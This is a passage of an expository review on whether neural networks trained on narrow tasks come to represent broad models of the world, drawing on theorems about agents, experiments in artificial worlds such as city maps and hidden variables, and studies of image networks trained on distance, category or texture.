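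Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. If n is greater than 1, an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.25 at n = 10 and 0.024 at n = 1,000. At a depth of 10, the estimate could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, too wide a range to amount to much of a model. A long horizon can make up for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but on goals of depth 1,000, still reveals P to within about 0.07. An agent could know very little about rare events, however, because the bound can exceed their probability. For P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 10, it is about 0.05, five times P.

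### How an agent's choices reveal its model

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet on how often an outcome will occur. Suppose a lever turns a red object blue 30% of the time, and another action turns it red again. An observer who doesn't know the 30% gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. The agent can press button L, pull the lever on a red object 20 times, and succeed if the object turns blue at most k times. Or it can press button R, do the same, and succeed if the object turns blue more than k times. It has to choose a button before the first pull.

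When k is 5, the chance of at most five changes is 0.42, so a competent agent presses R. When k is 6, the chance of at most six changes is 0.61, so it presses L. The observer sees the agent switch buttons at 6 out of 20 and estimates the probability as 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch there, because pressing the wrong button at any value of k would reduce its chance of success by more than the 10% that δ allows. An agent with δ = 0.3 could press L when k is 5, since 0.42 is just over 70% of the 0.58 chance it would have with R, and the observer would then estimate 0.25. This is why the bound depends on δ. Adding pulls makes the goal deeper and lets the observer estimate the probability more finely.

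The bound is useless at n = 1, and Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no other method would do better. If an agent is optimal at goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities. For example, an agent that wants a blue object immediately has to know that the lever is its best chance, but it makes the same choice whether the lever works 30% or 90% of the time.

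A network that estimates the distance to an object in a picture resembles the second kind of agent, because it gives one answer and doesn't have to plan for what happens afterwards. The theorem about long-term goals therefore gives no reason to expect the network to represent how objects move or what changes their color.

Richens and colleagues also tested the extraction method on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Apparently, a model can be extracted from an agent's choices even if the agent fails at some goals, at least in a world this small.

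### Weaker agents and narrower goals

The original proof covers only agents that never act at random, see the whole state and can handle a huge variety of goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that none of these conditions is necessary, though dropping them has some drawbacks. If an agent can choose at random, its failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise it could toss a coin to decide which button to press, and we could learn nothing from its choices.

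Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by giving each only two alternatives. For example, the agent might have to bet on either one success with the lever or several failures in a row. The chance of one success is 0.3, the chance of three straight failures is 0.34, and the chance of four is 0.24. An optimal agent therefore prefers three failures to one success, but one success to four failures. An observer can calculate from these two choices alone that the lever works between about 28% and 32% of the time. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than before.

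In the extension to partial observation, an agent may have to know the transition probabilities of a world in which everything looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the world's true states, even if the agent can't see them, so it can achieve a goal without noticing. The agent uses its knowledge only to choose a button on the first move, and after that, acting at random is as good as anything else. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in such a world wouldn't need to know anything about it.

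So a theorem can guarantee a broad model only if the goals it considers cover a broad range of states and actions. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version for agents with a limited range of actions. They use Gibson's term "affordance" for an action that will have its intended result in the current situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm when the block is within reach, but not when it is across the room. If an agent is good at long sequences of afforded actions, an observer can extract an accurate transition model for those actions, but the theorem guarantees nothing about any others. Such an agent is somewhere between narrow and broad, since it takes few actions but might predict a great deal about their effects.

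A partial model can also be more useful than a complete one. Khetarpal and colleagues used a language model to predict the results of a simulated robot arm's actions on three blocks. The planner found a rewarding state after 2.75 simulations on average when it considered only actions that the language model classified as affordances. It found none within its limit of four simulations when it considered all actions. The researchers imposed this restriction, so the experiment shows that narrowness can help a planner but not that training produces it.

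Even a perfect transition model can leave out causal relationships. If the distance and color of objects tend to change together, the transition probabilities may not show whether one affects the other. An agent can pursue any goal in its own world without knowing this, but it may need to know if the way that world works changes. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

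### Many tasks and a preference for simple functions

A system could have all the information it needs but hold it in an awkward form, as in the code that replaces the color bit with a "matching" bit (near and red, or far and blue). In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask when training would instead lead a network to represent the variables that generated the data.

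The theory represents every yes-or-no property as +1 or −1 and every function of the properties as a polynomial. The *degree* of a function is the largest number of properties multiplied together in any one term. Reporting color has degree 1. Reporting whether an object is of a matching kind has degree 2, because the matching bit is distance times color. A solution's complexity is the degree of the step from the input to the internal representation plus the degree of the step from there to the answers. The theory assumes that training finds the least complex solution, which is an idealized version of the preference for simple functions that experiments have found in many networks.

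Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single task, computing the answer directly never takes more work than first building a general-purpose representation. Many tasks can share one representation, so building it may be worth the work. But if the tasks are a random sample of all possible functions, every representation that keeps all the information requires the same amount of work on average. For example, a code with a color bit makes color easier to report and matching harder, while a code with a matching bit does the reverse.

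The result changes if simple functions of the true properties come up as tasks even slightly more often than they would in a random sample. In the limit of infinitely many tasks, the most efficient representation then consists of the true properties, though their order and which value of each counts as +1 may differ.

This is an impressive result about the form of a representation, but it reveals little about breadth. The tasks together depend on every hidden property, so the network has to know about color. A few tasks even ask for a hidden property directly, though the paper suggests that the proof may not need these. The theorem explains why the network would keep color as a separate bit, but not why it would keep color if no task depended on it. In the theorem, the network also has exactly as many internal bits as there are hidden properties.

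The result can fail if the network's design makes the wrong functions easy to represent. Standard networks can fit a curve such as x³ closely within the range of their training data but go wrong outside it, because they build curves out of straight pieces. Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the units in each layer with units that either squared their input or passed it on unchanged, and the networks became much better at extending the curve beyond that range.

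### Why separate networks might converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. One of their reasons is the *multitask scaling hypothesis*. Any representation good enough for a thousand tasks is good enough for the first hundred of them, but the reverse isn't true, so the set of adequate representations shrinks as tasks are added. The set of value-equivalent models shrinks for the same reason. Another reason they give for convergence is that networks are biased toward simple solutions, and the laws governing the world may be simple.

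The hypothesis is about trends in large, general models. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers don't agree on what even these networks are converging to, and different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. Huh and colleagues themselves expected that systems specialized for one task might not converge. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that convergence depends on the variety of the tasks, and can occur as long as the tasks together cover the variables underlying the data. A network trained only to report distance doesn't meet that condition. Researchers have since tested the multitask hypothesis on networks trained on city maps, where they could control the number of tasks.

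The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed a related idea in 2024, the *contravariance principle*. It says that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so the more alike any two solutions are likely to be. They offered it to explain why networks trained on hard visual tasks resemble the brain's visual system. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi turn the principle into theorems.

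Two layers are called weakly aligned if the activity in one is a linear function of the activity in the other, plus a constant. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, apart from scale. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned both before and after a step that replaces negative values with zero. Each unit that takes part in this step puts a kink in the network's response where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove or create a kink, so the kinks in the two networks have to coincide, and the units that the task depends on have to match. The theorem defines a task's difficulty as the minimum number of such units that any network of that design needs in that layer. If the layer has 100 units and the task needs at least 60, at least 60 of them have a match.

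Another theorem shows that if two minimal networks (those with no redundant units in any layer) agree at the last layer, they must be strongly aligned at the layer before, and so on toward the input, except in rare special cases. Most networks in use have more units than their task needs, and the digit classifier that Braun and colleagues adjusted to produce pictures of elephants shows how much freedom the extra units allow. *Contravariance Theory* leaves open whether brains and trained networks are close enough to minimal, and whether training avoids the special cases.

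Minimality also makes these theorems a poor argument for breadth. In the three-property world, two minimal networks trained to report distance will match perfectly, because each has only one bit. Nayebi proves something similar for agents. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither stores more than the tests require, their memories are the same apart from labels. Networks that converge in this way have converged on the narrowest representation that is enough for their tasks, so they will be broad only if those tasks were broad.

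### From what a system must know to what is inside it

The model that Richens and colleagues extract is a property of an agent's choices across many goals. An agent could be an enormous table that lists the right first move for every goal. An observer could find the lever's 30% by looking for where the entries change from R to L, but no entry contains that number and the agent never calculates it. The theorem is still true of this agent. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

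A probe, by contrast, reads a property from the activity that a single input produces. Each choice of button shows only whether a probability is above or below some threshold, so the observer needs many choices to estimate it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that any one pattern of activity encodes the transition probabilities, or where in the network to look for them. We still have some reason to expect an internal model. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real agent could store a table of them all. It would need a compact way to generate its choices, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. This is a plausible guess about engineering that probes and interventions could test.

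An agent may also have an accurate model but plan so badly that it fails at most of its goals. The extraction method could then miss the model, while a probe might find it.

All these theorems set a minimum for what a system must learn, and a system can learn more. Grimm and colleagues note that the true model of the world is value equivalent for every set of policies and guesses, so it is always an acceptable model, however narrow the task. A distance network that records the color of every object is also consistent with the theorems, as long as it gets the distances right.

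The definition of a minimal representation also doesn't cover how a network gets from its input to its answer. In the three-property world, each object's distance is given, but a network that takes photographs as input has to infer it. A car that takes up only a few pixels is probably far away, whereas a toy car of the same size in the picture is probably close, so distinguishing the two helps the network estimate distance. A minimal last layer would represent only distance, but earlier layers might have to represent the kind of object. How many such properties a network needs to represent depends on which cues the photographs contain and which ones it learns to use.

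## Experiments in artificial worlds whose contents are known

Nobody has a complete list of the cues in a photograph, so it is hard to tell which ones a network trained on photographs doesn't represent. Some researchers avoid this problem by building an artificial world. They decide which properties exist, what input the network gets and what task it is trained on, then check whether the trained network represents each property. They can also change the task while keeping the world the same, which is rarely possible with real data.

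### Maps in networks that never see a map

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, built a world from the positions of 5,075 real cities on a flat map. Each city's name is a random number that gives no hint of its location. Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete lines of text such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities. There were seven such tasks, with a million lines for each. The text never included the cities' coordinates.

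| Task | What the model reports | How the cities are arranged inside a model trained on this task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | In threads |
| Triangle area | The area of the triangle between three cities | In arcs |
| Angle | The angle that three cities form | On a sheet |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | In separate clumps |
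| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group of others | In a diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline around a group of cities | On a sheet |
| Crossing | Whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others | The model failed to learn the task |

Park then fitted linear probes to read each city's coordinates from the activity that its name produced, and scored them on cities left out of the fitting. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect reading and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. R² came close to 1 for six of the seven tasks. The information could not have been there before training, because the cities' names were random numbers unrelated to their positions. As a further check, the crossing model had the same design but never learned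 its task, and its R² never rose.

The model isn't given the cities' coordinates, but every answer depends on them. The million distance lines cover fewer than a tenth of the nearly 13 million pairs of cities, so a model that gets the other pairs right needs some equivalent of a map. Even a perfectly narrow representation would therefore include position. The experiment shows that networks can recover the hidden causes their task depends on. A city's population or language would have been a non-target property, but the data included neither, so the experiment leaves open whether networks also keep information their task doesn't depend on.

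The arrangements in the table come from plots of the directions in which each model's activity varied most. They looked broadly similar when Park repeated the training from different random weights. They settled within about the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving. A probe can find the same map whether the arrangement is a thread or a sheet, because it picks out the few directions that track position and ignores the rest. Park warns that "linear probing only surfaces what we look for".

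### Training on more than one task

Models trained on different single tasks were often dissimilar, with CKA scores as low as 0.48. When Park trained models on two tasks each, every score between different pairs of tasks was above 0.84. This was true even of models with no task in common, such as one trained on distance and area and another trained on compass directions and perimeters. The average score for such models leveled off at about 0.85 in the later layers, and a third task added little.

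Park takes this as partial support for the multitask scaling hypothesis, the idea that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one. Each model processed 42 million lines in total, so longer training can't explain the result. But the two-task models were trained on twice as many different lines, so the variety of the data may have contributed as well as the variety of the tasks.

The convergence is weak evidence that the representations are broad. All seven tasks depend on the same two numbers per city, so the models converged on a way of arranging those two numbers, and nothing in the tasks required a third.

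A model trained only on the crossing task stayed near chance. When Park paired crossing with any of the other six tasks, the model learned both. Park suggests that the second task led the model to build coordinates, which it could then use for crossing. If so, a network may need broader training to learn the representation that its narrow task requires.

### Adding a hundred new cities

Park also tested whether knowledge learned from one task carries over to the others. A model trained on all seven tasks developed an internal map so regular that, even without a probe, a plot of its main directions of variation looked like a map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 lines from a single task, each mentioning at least one new city. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original lines so that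 the model wouldn't forget the old cities. If all seven tasks use one map, a model that learns a new city's location from angles should also be able to give the city's distance from Paris.

After fine-tuning on angles, the model improved substantially on the new cities in all the tasks. After fine-tuning on distances, it could give distances for the new cities but did no better on anything else.

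Fine-tuning on distance also did harm when combined with other tasks. Park expected a model fine-tuned on two tasks to do as well on each test as the better of the two models fine-tuned on just one of them. Models whose two tasks included distance fell short of this, and sometimes did worse than a model fine-tuned only on the other task. A probe fitted to the old cities also misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when distance was one of the two tasks.

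Park hypothesizes that training on distance stores the new cities in parts of the activity that the shared map doesn't use. The location of Atlantis wasn't the problem, because a model that had the new cities in its data from the start placed them as accurately as any others. A model with about four times as many weights showed the same pattern, so size wasn't the problem either. The data probably contained enough information, since distances to three known cities fix a new city's position as long as the three aren't in a line.

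Tasks whose single-task models resembled those of the other tasks tended to spread new knowledge better, but this is only a correlation, and distance is the only task that Park classes as clearly different. The seven-task model had a very clean map, yet new knowledge sometimes failed to reach it. A probe's success on what a network has already learned is therefore a poor guide to how the network will handle new knowledge.

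### How many things a target asks for

The tasks in Park's world depended on all of its contents. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, built worlds in which the target could depend on only some of the contents. The main experiments use a network similar to DreamerV3, a system that learns to predict its surroundings. The network receives a stream of small images and compresses each into an internal state. It is trained both to reconstruct the image from that state and to predict the target.

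Four slowly changing hidden numbers determine part of each image. A distractor that varies much more determines the rest and dominates the reconstruction. A linear probe can read the hidden numbers from the raw images with an R² of about 0.85, so if the internal state lacks these numbers, the training is the cause.

When the target was a weighted sum of the four hidden numbers, a probe of the network's internal state recovered the four numbers with an R² of only 0.10 and the sum with an R² of 0.49. When the target was all four numbers, the R² for the four rose to 0.765. So the network trained on the sum mostly discarded non-target properties that were easy to read from its input.

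Those two networks also differed in how they produced their predictions, so Vakalis ran a closer comparison that varied only the number of independent targets. Write L for the list of hidden numbers and Y = UᵀL for the list of targets, where each column of U holds the weights for one target. The *supervision rank* is then

r = rank(Cov(Y))

where Cov(Y) is the table of how the targets vary together. The rank is the number of targets left after removing any that follow from the others. In the three-property world, a network that reports distance, color and the sum of the two has a supervision rank of 2, because anyone who knows the distance and the color can work out the sum.

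As Vakalis raised the supervision rank from one to four, the number of dimensions a probe could recover from the hidden state also rose from one to four. Giving a single target more weight in training didn't add a second dimension. Shuffling the targets among the training examples removed the effect, so the extra dimensions came from the content of the targets. The same pattern appeared, on average over three runs, in the part of the network that predicts future reward. This fits Grimm and colleagues' result that a model used to calculate more values has less freedom to be wrong about the world.

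A narrow target doesn't always produce a narrow state, though. In another of Vakalis's worlds, the four hidden properties were plainly visible in every observation and there was no dominant distractor. The network recovered all four whether its target was one number, the full set or nothing, because it couldn't reconstruct its observations without them. Reconstruction is itself a broad task, since it covers every part of the observation. A network trained only to report distance has no reconstruction objective, so it is closer to a network with a single target and no reconstruction, which Vakalis didn't test.

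What a probe finds also depends on where researchers place it. The network's internal state has two parts, one of which carries memory from moment to moment. At first, the hidden numbers were missing from the other part even when they were the target, because the network was predicting them from the memory part. They appeared in the other part once Vakalis forced the prediction to go through it. Someone who had probed only that part of the original network would have wrongly concluded that the network did not represent its target.

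### Information that was available and not learned

Vakalis tested whether networks need to know everything that affects the next observation in order to predict it. A hidden coefficient determined how strongly one signal depended on its own previous value. No single observation reveals the coefficient, but a simple statistic calculated from successive observations recovers it with an R² of 0.81. Vakalis trained five networks to predict the next observation, and probes did not find the coefficient in any of them.

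The likely reason is that even perfect use of the coefficient would have reduced the networks' prediction error by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis made the coefficient itself a training target, one network learned it well (R² of 0.78). Another memorized its training examples instead, and learned the coefficient only when Vakalis gave that target ten times the weight. Vakalis describes this analysis as exploratory, and it covers only one artificial world. Still, it shows why the usefulness of a piece of information for prediction is weak evidence that a network has learned it.

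Networks can also fail to use one source of information because they have another. In another experiment, a network could get a hidden parameter either directly from each image or, with more difficulty, from how the system responded to known inputs over time. Vakalis predicted that the network would rely on whichever source's absence would hurt its performance more, and then varied which source that was. The network relied on the direct source every time. It could use the other source, because it recovered the parameter with an R² of 0.90 when trained without the direct one.

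Chance also affects what a network represents. Vakalis trained twenty networks that differed only in their random starting points and other random choices during training. A probe could read a hidden parameter from nine of them. A single trained network is therefore weak evidence about what its task leads networks to represent, especially when a property is barely worth learning.

### One picture, two kinds of network

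Networks can also differ in how they organize the same knowledge. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its color, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting any internal unit's activity over the same positions also produces a picture, which lets researchers see everything the unit does.

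Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm made altered copies of the networks that generated them, sometimes adding new units. Nobody set a target, and over many generations visitors arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple, among thousands of others.

Kumar and colleagues converted these three networks into standard layered ones that compute exactly the same thing. They then trained networks with the same layered designs, starting from random weights, to reproduce the pictures by gradient descent, the usual training method. The pictures these networks produced looked practically identical to the originals.

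The networks were very different internally. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry was present from the early layers onward, and separate units corresponded to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units showed irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only at the output. Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, changing some weights opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, and changing another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually just distorted the picture.

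They call the trained networks' representations *fractured* and *entangled*. A representation is fractured if separate pieces of the network do what one piece could, such as drawing the two matching halves of a skull. It is entangled if things that should vary independently change together, such as the apple's stem and its body. The ideal is a *unified factored representation*, which handles each regularity once and represents independent things separately.

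These disorganized networks came from ordinary training, unlike the digit classifier with elephants inside it. But a fractured network isn't necessarily narrow, because it could represent every property in a scene and still use a different mechanism for each part of the picture.

### Whether gradient descent is to blame

Kumar and colleagues checked whether the patchworks were an effect of looking at individual units, since a tidy representation could be hidden in combinations of them. They plotted the main directions of variation in a layer's activity and changed the weights in random combinations, and the trained networks still looked disorganized. Networks with more conventional units gave similar results.

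A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the two kinds of network had different histories. The skull's ancestors in Picbreeder were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, and people had selected them partly for their symmetry. The trained network was only trained to match one picture pixel by pixel. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the order of learning may matter more than the algorithm. In an earlier experiment, the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced bloated networks when given a fixed target picture.

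*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can judge images. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its parts didn't correspond neatly to features such as the eyes and mouth. Open-ended search seems to help even without people, though human taste probably helped make the original Picbreeder networks tidy.

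Gradient descent can also do better than it did in the original comparison. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept an evolved network's pattern of connections, retrained the other weights, and found that many units became symmetric. They also scored each network by the share of its weights that they could change slightly while an AI judge still recognized the object. Removing units that duplicated one another raised the score to as much as 0.28, while other ways of shrinking a network to the same size left it at zero. The best networks in the comparison scored between 0.57 and 0.86. The best number of layers differed from picture to picture.

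Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the objective instead. They added a second, small network to compress the first one's internal activity, and trained the first to be easy to compress as well as accurate. The butterfly network then developed more regular and symmetric units, though not from every random starting point, and it drew the butterfly's body slightly less well. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original comparison, which this work revises. Fracture now looks like a common result of training on one fixed target, and researchers can reduce it by changing the design or the objective.

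It is less clear how much fracture matters. Kumar and colleagues argue that it should make networks worse at generalizing and at learning new things, but they didn't train either kind of network on a new task. Sheppard and colleagues came closer to testing this by training a transformer on half of all the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. With a standard technique for keeping weights small, the transformer typically took 98,000 training steps to solve 99% of the other half. With the compressing network added, the fastest version took 8,000. Pressure toward regular representations seems to help a network generalize. But a compressing network with fixed random weights also gave up to a threefold speedup, so part of the benefit may come from constraining the activity in almost any way.

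The evidence from large language models is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, released in 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 got both right, but we can't tell from its answers alone whether it had learned a single procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover both cases.

### What small worlds leave out

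Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network learned to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. With enough examples, a single mechanism for symmetry might become easier to learn than many separate ones, or the network might just accumulate more patches. We can't tell which would happen from a network that draws one picture, and large models learn from a huge variety of examples. Park's and Vakalis's networks are also very small by current standards, and both researchers caution against extending their results to natural data.

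Small worlds also make it easier to determine what a network represents. Vakalis could say that a network had recovered one dimension out of four because its world had only four. Nobody can list every dimension of the world behind photographs or text, so nobody can calculate what share of them a network trained on such data represents. Large systems also often learn a broad task before a narrow one, whereas most of the networks in these experiments started from random weights.

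Researchers often make the properties of a small artificial world independent of one another. For a network trained to estimate distance, this is perhaps the most important difference from photographs, where even color can be a clue to distance because distant hills look bluer. A network that can ignore most of an artificial world when predicting its target might therefore learn to represent much more of a real one.

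## Image networks trained to answer a single question

In a photograph, an object's position, size, shape and lighting all affect the same pixels, so a network that reports one of these properties may need information about the others. Most of the networks researchers have studied for this are convolutional networks. Their early layers apply the same small filters to every patch of an image, and later layers combine the results over increasingly large areas. Engineers often train them on ImageNet, more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and score them only on whether they give the right category.

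### Position, size and pose

A network trained only to recognize objects can also carry information about their position, size and pose, even though an object's category doesn't depend on them. In one such network, the last hidden layer gave the best readings of every property. Neuroscientists found a similar pattern in macaques in 2016, when they recorded from the ventral stream, a series of brain areas that primates use to recognize objects. The test images showed 64 objects at varying positions, sizes and angles in front of unrelated photographs. Position, size and pose were easier to read from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the stream, than from earlier areas. This is evidence against the idea that a system that categorizes objects discards these properties stage by stage until only the category remains. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) note in *Orthogonal Representations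 of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the macaque result was contrary to what researchers had believed.

The later stages make the information in the image easier to extract, but add none of their own. A linear probe of the pixels couldn't reliably locate a chair in a cluttered room, because the chair may be darker than the wall in one picture and lighter in the next.

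A network can record an object's position without interfering with recognition if the two signals are orthogonal, as *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* explains. Suppose a network calculates its score for "dog" as a weighted sum w·h of its activity h, and moving the dog changes the activity by d. The score changes by w·d, which is zero if d is at right angles to w, so the network could record exactly where the dog is and still give the same answer everywhere. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* found roughly this kind of separation in macaque IT and in the top layers of networks. In both, the parts that responded to orientation weren't selective for complex objects.

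Zeman and colleagues tested whether networks also retain information about shape. They used 54 grayscale pictures in six categories, with the same nine types of shape in every category. For each layer of four networks trained on ImageNet, they measured which pairs of pictures produced similar activity and compared the results with people's judgments of which pairs were similar in shape and which were similar in category. At the last layer, the correlation with shape was between 0.32 and 0.36, about as high as at the first. The correlation with category stayed near chance until the last few layers, then reached 0.24 to 0.37. So the networks still represented shape where they represented category best. In ordinary photographs, though, shape is a clue to category, so retaining it is useful for the task the networks were trained on.

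### A network trained only to report distance

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to estimate spatial properties and checked whether the networks also came to represent object categories. They used a 3D graphics engine to generate images, each showing one of 548 object models from 117 categories at a random position, distance and angle against a random background. Because the engine placed every object, the researchers knew the correct spatial properties and category for each image.

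Researchers trained networks of the same design on the same 1.3 million images, but to answer different questions. One network estimated only the distance to the object. Others estimated the object's position in the image, its rotation, its category, or all four properties at once.

The researchers then compared each network with recordings from the ventral stream of primates. To calculate a brain-alignment score, they predicted the neurons' responses from weighted sums of a layer's activity and checked the predictions on new images. They did this for four brain areas, using the layer that best fitted each one, and averaged the results. A second score, behavioral alignment, measures how closely a network's pattern of choices in naming objects matches that of primates. It always uses the second-to-last layer.

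| Training task | Number of outputs | Brain alignment | Behavioral alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 0.238 | 0.020 |
| Distance | 1 | 0.399 | 0.107 |
| Position in the image | 2 | 0.405 | 0.072 |
| Rotation | 6 | 0.403 | 0.171 |
| Category | 117 | 0.412 | 0.440 |
| All tasks together | 674 | 0.411 | 0.413 |

The distance network reached 97% of the brain-alignment score of the network trained on everything. This slightly overstates their similarity, because even an untrained network gets more than half that score. Despite having only one output, the distance network improved on the untrained network by 93% as much as the network trained on everything did. More data wouldn't have separated the networks, because the scores leveled off between one and ten million images in a further test with up to 100 million.

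On the behavioral test, however, the distance network scored only about a quarter as high as the network trained on everything. Xie and colleagues point out that this test may favor networks trained on categories, because it consists of categorizing. The behavioral score also depends on a layer right next to the output, whereas the layers that best fitted the brain areas were mostly early or middle ones.

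CKA gave similar results. In the early and middle layers, networks trained on different questions were often as similar as networks trained on the same question from different random starting weights. Networks trained on different questions diverged in the last few layers, and the rotation networks diverged most. The similarity in brain alignment also depends partly on which recordings researchers use. On five other sets of recordings from IT, the spatially trained networks did significantly worse than the category networks on two and better on one.

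A high alignment score doesn't show which properties a network represents. Kamitani (2026), in *Beyond Object-Level Alignment*, simulated a brain that represented five properties of an object: its horizontal position, vertical position, size, angle and color. One model kept only the two position properties, and another kept only the other three. On one standard measure, both scored 0.99, the same as a model that kept all five. On a measure of how well each model predicted the simulated brain's activity, they scored 0.55 and 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the complete model, but these scores didn't show which properties were missing. Researchers therefore have to probe a distance network for categories to find out whether it represents them.

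### Varying a property that the task ignores

Xie and colleagues could read an object's category from the early and middle layers of networks trained on distance, position or rotation about as well as from those of networks trained on category. In most cases they could read it much better than from an untrained network, so the training had made the categories easier to read.

To find out why, they changed how much a non-target property, object category, varied in the training images. They made another 1.3 million images using objects from a single category and trained new networks on them to report distance, position or rotation. They then probed the new and original networks with the same test images, which included all 117 categories. The original networks, which had seen more categories in training, encoded category better in their middle layers. Training on many kinds of object could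 instead have taught a network to ignore the differences between them, since a distance estimate has to be right for a chair as well as for an apple.

The researchers repeated the experiment with position as the non-target property. To hold position constant, they pointed the virtual camera straight at every object, so that it always appeared in the center. Again, the middle layers encoded position better when it had varied during training, even in networks trained to report category. In the last two layers of those category networks, however, varying position during training made it harder to read. The first of these two layers averages activity over the whole image, which makes position easy to discard during training.

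A distance network may learn about categories because it needs some information about an object's shape and viewing angle, which both affect how long the object appears. It didn't need to distinguish real cars from toy ones, because Xie and colleagues scaled all their objects to the same length. The need is clearer for rotation, because the angles were measured from a standard view of each object. A network can't determine how far a chair has turned from that view without in some sense recognizing the chair.

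Xie and colleagues found it more surprising that networks trained only on position also encoded category. Perhaps a network must learn what objects look like to find them against unpredictable backgrounds, and the features that distinguish a chair from a garden also help distinguish it from a lamp.

The experiment doesn't fully establish what the extra variation taught the networks. A network trained on one category had never encountered the parts and outlines of the objects in the other 116, and it may have encoded their categories badly because it lacked features for unfamiliar shapes. If so, the other networks may have learned more shapes without learning anything about categories themselves. Probes can't easily distinguish learning shapes from learning categories. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, a study of recordings from single neurons in the human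 visual system, found that linear probes could reliably read category even from data in which the neurons responded only to shape.

Either way, these networks learned far more than one number about each scene. By contrast, Vakalis's networks, which had to predict a single weighted sum, discarded properties that were easy to read from the raw images. The two results are compatible. Vakalis's task needed only one combination of the hidden numbers, and a network could calculate it without first working out each number. In a realistic image, no calculation as simple as a weighted sum of pixels gives the distance to an object, so the network has to build intermediate features, which are also useful for other questions. This would also explain why the middle layers represent a broad range of properties and the layers closer to the output represent fewer.

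All these findings concern what the networks encode. Xie and colleagues didn't alter the category information inside a distance network to see whether its estimates changed, so the network may encode categories in its middle layers without using them to estimate distance.

### Texture and shape

Much of the evidence that image networks are narrow comes from tests of which image features they use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed 1,280 cue-conflict images to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. In each image they had made, an object's shape suggested one category and its surface texture another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The people and the networks had to choose among the same 16 categories, and the participants' instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

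When people gave one of the two possible answers, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it only 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. The researchers had used only objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately, so trouble recognizing the original images doesn't explain the networks' lower percentages. Both people and networks found many of the combined images hard to recognize, but the percentages exclude those failures.

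ImageNet seems responsible for much of this reliance on texture. A network that processes only nine-by-nine-pixel patches cannot detect an object's overall shape, yet one included the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If a network can reach that accuracy using texture, training puts little pressure on it to use shape.

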